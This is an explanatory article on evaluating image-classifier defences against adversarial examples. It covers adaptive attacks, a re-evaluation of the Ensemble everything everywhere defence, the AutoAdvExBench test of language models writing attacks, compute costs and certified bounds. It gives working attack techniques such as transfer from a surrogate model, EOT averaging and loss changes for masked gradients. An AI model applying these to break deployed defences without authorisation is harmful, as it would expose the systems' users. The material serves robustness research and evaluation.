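Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences. The designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, often by reusing one that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques, but no single strategy worked on every defence.

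Attacks from different families can all fail against the same defense. One of the thirteen, a detector by Roth and colleagues (2019), adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits change. Carlini-Wagner examples lie close to the decision boundary, so a little noise often changes their label. PGD examples lie well beyond the boundary, but they give the wrong class an unusually large lead, which noise reduces. The detector can catch both, so combining the two attacks doesn't help.

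Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for a perturbation that gave an image nearly the same logits as an ordinary image of another class. The defence's designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its examples without EOT and none with it.

Another case was k-winners-take-all, the method behind the Xiao model. Its output has jumps, so a gradient describes only a tiny region around the image. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps to find the slope across a wider region. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left the Xiao model at 18.50%, perhaps on a different network, since the originally reported accuracies differ slightly.

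Adaptive testing has no clear stopping point. Carlini and colleagues admit that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy them all. The result also depends on the evaluator's skill and effort, so it is hard to compare defences that faced different adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues add that breaking a particular defence doesn't prove that its basic idea is worthless.

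*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as a response to the guidelines. AutoAttack combines varied attacks, as the guidelines recommend, but it can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble everything everywhere. They reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The defence makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to them, and classifies them using several layers of the network. It combines the layers' scores with an operation called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax adjusts the layers' scores and takes the third-highest, so one layer with an extreme score can't decide the result.

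Two results supported the claim. Accuracy stayed high under AutoAttack, and attacks that started from a blank image produced patterns resembling the target class. Earlier researchers had seen such patterns in robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attacks were strong enough. They used a method by Zimmermann and colleagues that retrains the model's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find all of them, but the original evaluation code found only 60%.

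They then trained the defence with the released code and attacked it with an L∞ limit of 8/255, adding one technique at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
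| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The transfer step replaced CrossMax with a simple average, created adversarial examples for that version and tested them on the real defence. This worked because the two versions shared the same network. Combining the two adapted attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.4 points, whereas adapting the attack to the defence had lowered it by 50 points.

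The test used only 100 images, so the final figures could be off by several points, but not by nearly enough to make the original claim true. The models also weren't exactly those in the original paper, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released the larger networks that produced their best results.

The re-evaluation also had a serious error at first. Each stage of its attack measured the size limit from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake. In the corrected version, one program saved the adversarial examples and a separate program checked them against the defence.

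Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, co-wrote the re-evaluation, which concludes that off-the-shelf tools such as AutoAttack are not sufficient. They agree with the advocates of adaptive attacks on this point.

### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could automate them. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and gave each model the code, 1,000 images and tools for writing and running programs. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original value.

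The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. It got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and an iterated attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't contain. But the models never found a remedy when gradients existed and pointed in unhelpful directions, which is the problem adaptive attacks have to solve.

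Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but far fewer of the real ones. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are little guide to what newer ones can do. They do show that language models can automate some attacks, at a cost of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Anyone can check the images from a successful attack, so it is as convincing from a language model as from a person. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a defence is robust, because the models often failed for reasons unrelated to the defence.

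### Other evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Masked gradients still hinder attacks outside the standard benchmarks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read voting ballots. Their confidence was often so close to 100% that the computed gradients were zero, as with defensive distillation. A modified DLR loss solved this problem. The modification was needed because the usual DLR formula uses the third-largest logit, and a classifier that only distinguishes filled marks from empty ones has just two logits. Even a set of attacks with no parameters to tune may therefore need changes before it can run on a new task.

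Some defences withstand adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. One of them, the Hyperprior model, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the whole defence, but failed against transferred examples and BPDA. Models that restored more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under all the attacks. Because the attacks covered several possible causes of gradient masking, this is fairly strong evidence that those models are robust. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, however, approximate gradients sometimes worked better than the true ones, which suggests some masking.

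*Auto-ART* (2026) reviews two further problems. It cites Li and colleagues, who showed that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients with certain training settings. It also cites Kassis and colleagues, who found that researchers had overestimated defences that clean images with a diffusion model, partly because they ran the random cleaning process only once per image. A reliable result for one model may therefore not hold for another trained or tested with different settings.

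### The cost of a thorough test

AutoAttack's three gradient-based components take up to 1,900 steps per image: 100 for APGD with cross-entropy and 900 for each of the two attacks that try nine target classes. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 additional queries. Croce and Hein say the total computation is similar to the average that defense designers had used in their own evaluations.

An evaluator who wants robust accuracy at one size limit can save time by running the fastest attack first and dropping each image once an attack breaks it. This doesn't work for measuring the median adversarial distance, because a later attack might find a smaller perturbation for an image that an earlier one broke.

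Randomised defences multiply the computation needed for testing. To test them, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and cut Square Attack to 1,000 iterations. For one especially slow defence, they used only 1,000 test images. Zhang and colleagues' adapted APGD took 1,000 steps with 100 gradients each, or 100,000 gradients per image. The attack on k-winners-take-all averaged across a total of 2 million perturbed images for each image it attacked.

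Researchers' time can limit an evaluation more than computing power does. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the nine ICLR defences took five times as long as attacking them, so they ask designers to release their code and trained models.

Running near-copies of the same attack is a poor use of limited computing time. If the cross-entropy loss has a zero gradient, a hundred more restarts with it won't help, but a single run with a different loss might. Athalye and colleagues nevertheless reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing time, because a defence that only makes attacks ten times slower hasn't become more robust.

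### What certified bounds add

A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label of a particular image. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound.

The most resistant MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested has both an attack result and a proven minimum accuracy. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, just above the proven minimum of 93.32%. A stronger attack within the same limit could therefore fool the network on at most 64 more of the 10,000 test digits. The network's designers had measured 96.38% with their own attacks. The proof couldn't have shown that this figure was too high, because 96.38% is also above the minimum.

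Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness to attacks where proofs are possible, but point out that most proof methods need a specially designed network. Proving anything about an arbitrary network often takes too much computation, even if the network is of modest size. In 2020, Croce and Hein wrote that provable defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, and combines the results. Its guarantee holds only with a certain probability, and it makes every classification much slower.

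A proof also covers only the images and the distance it was made for. The MNIST proof doesn't apply to digits outside the test set, and even for the 10,000 test digits, it doesn't rule out a successful attack that turns a few black pixels white.
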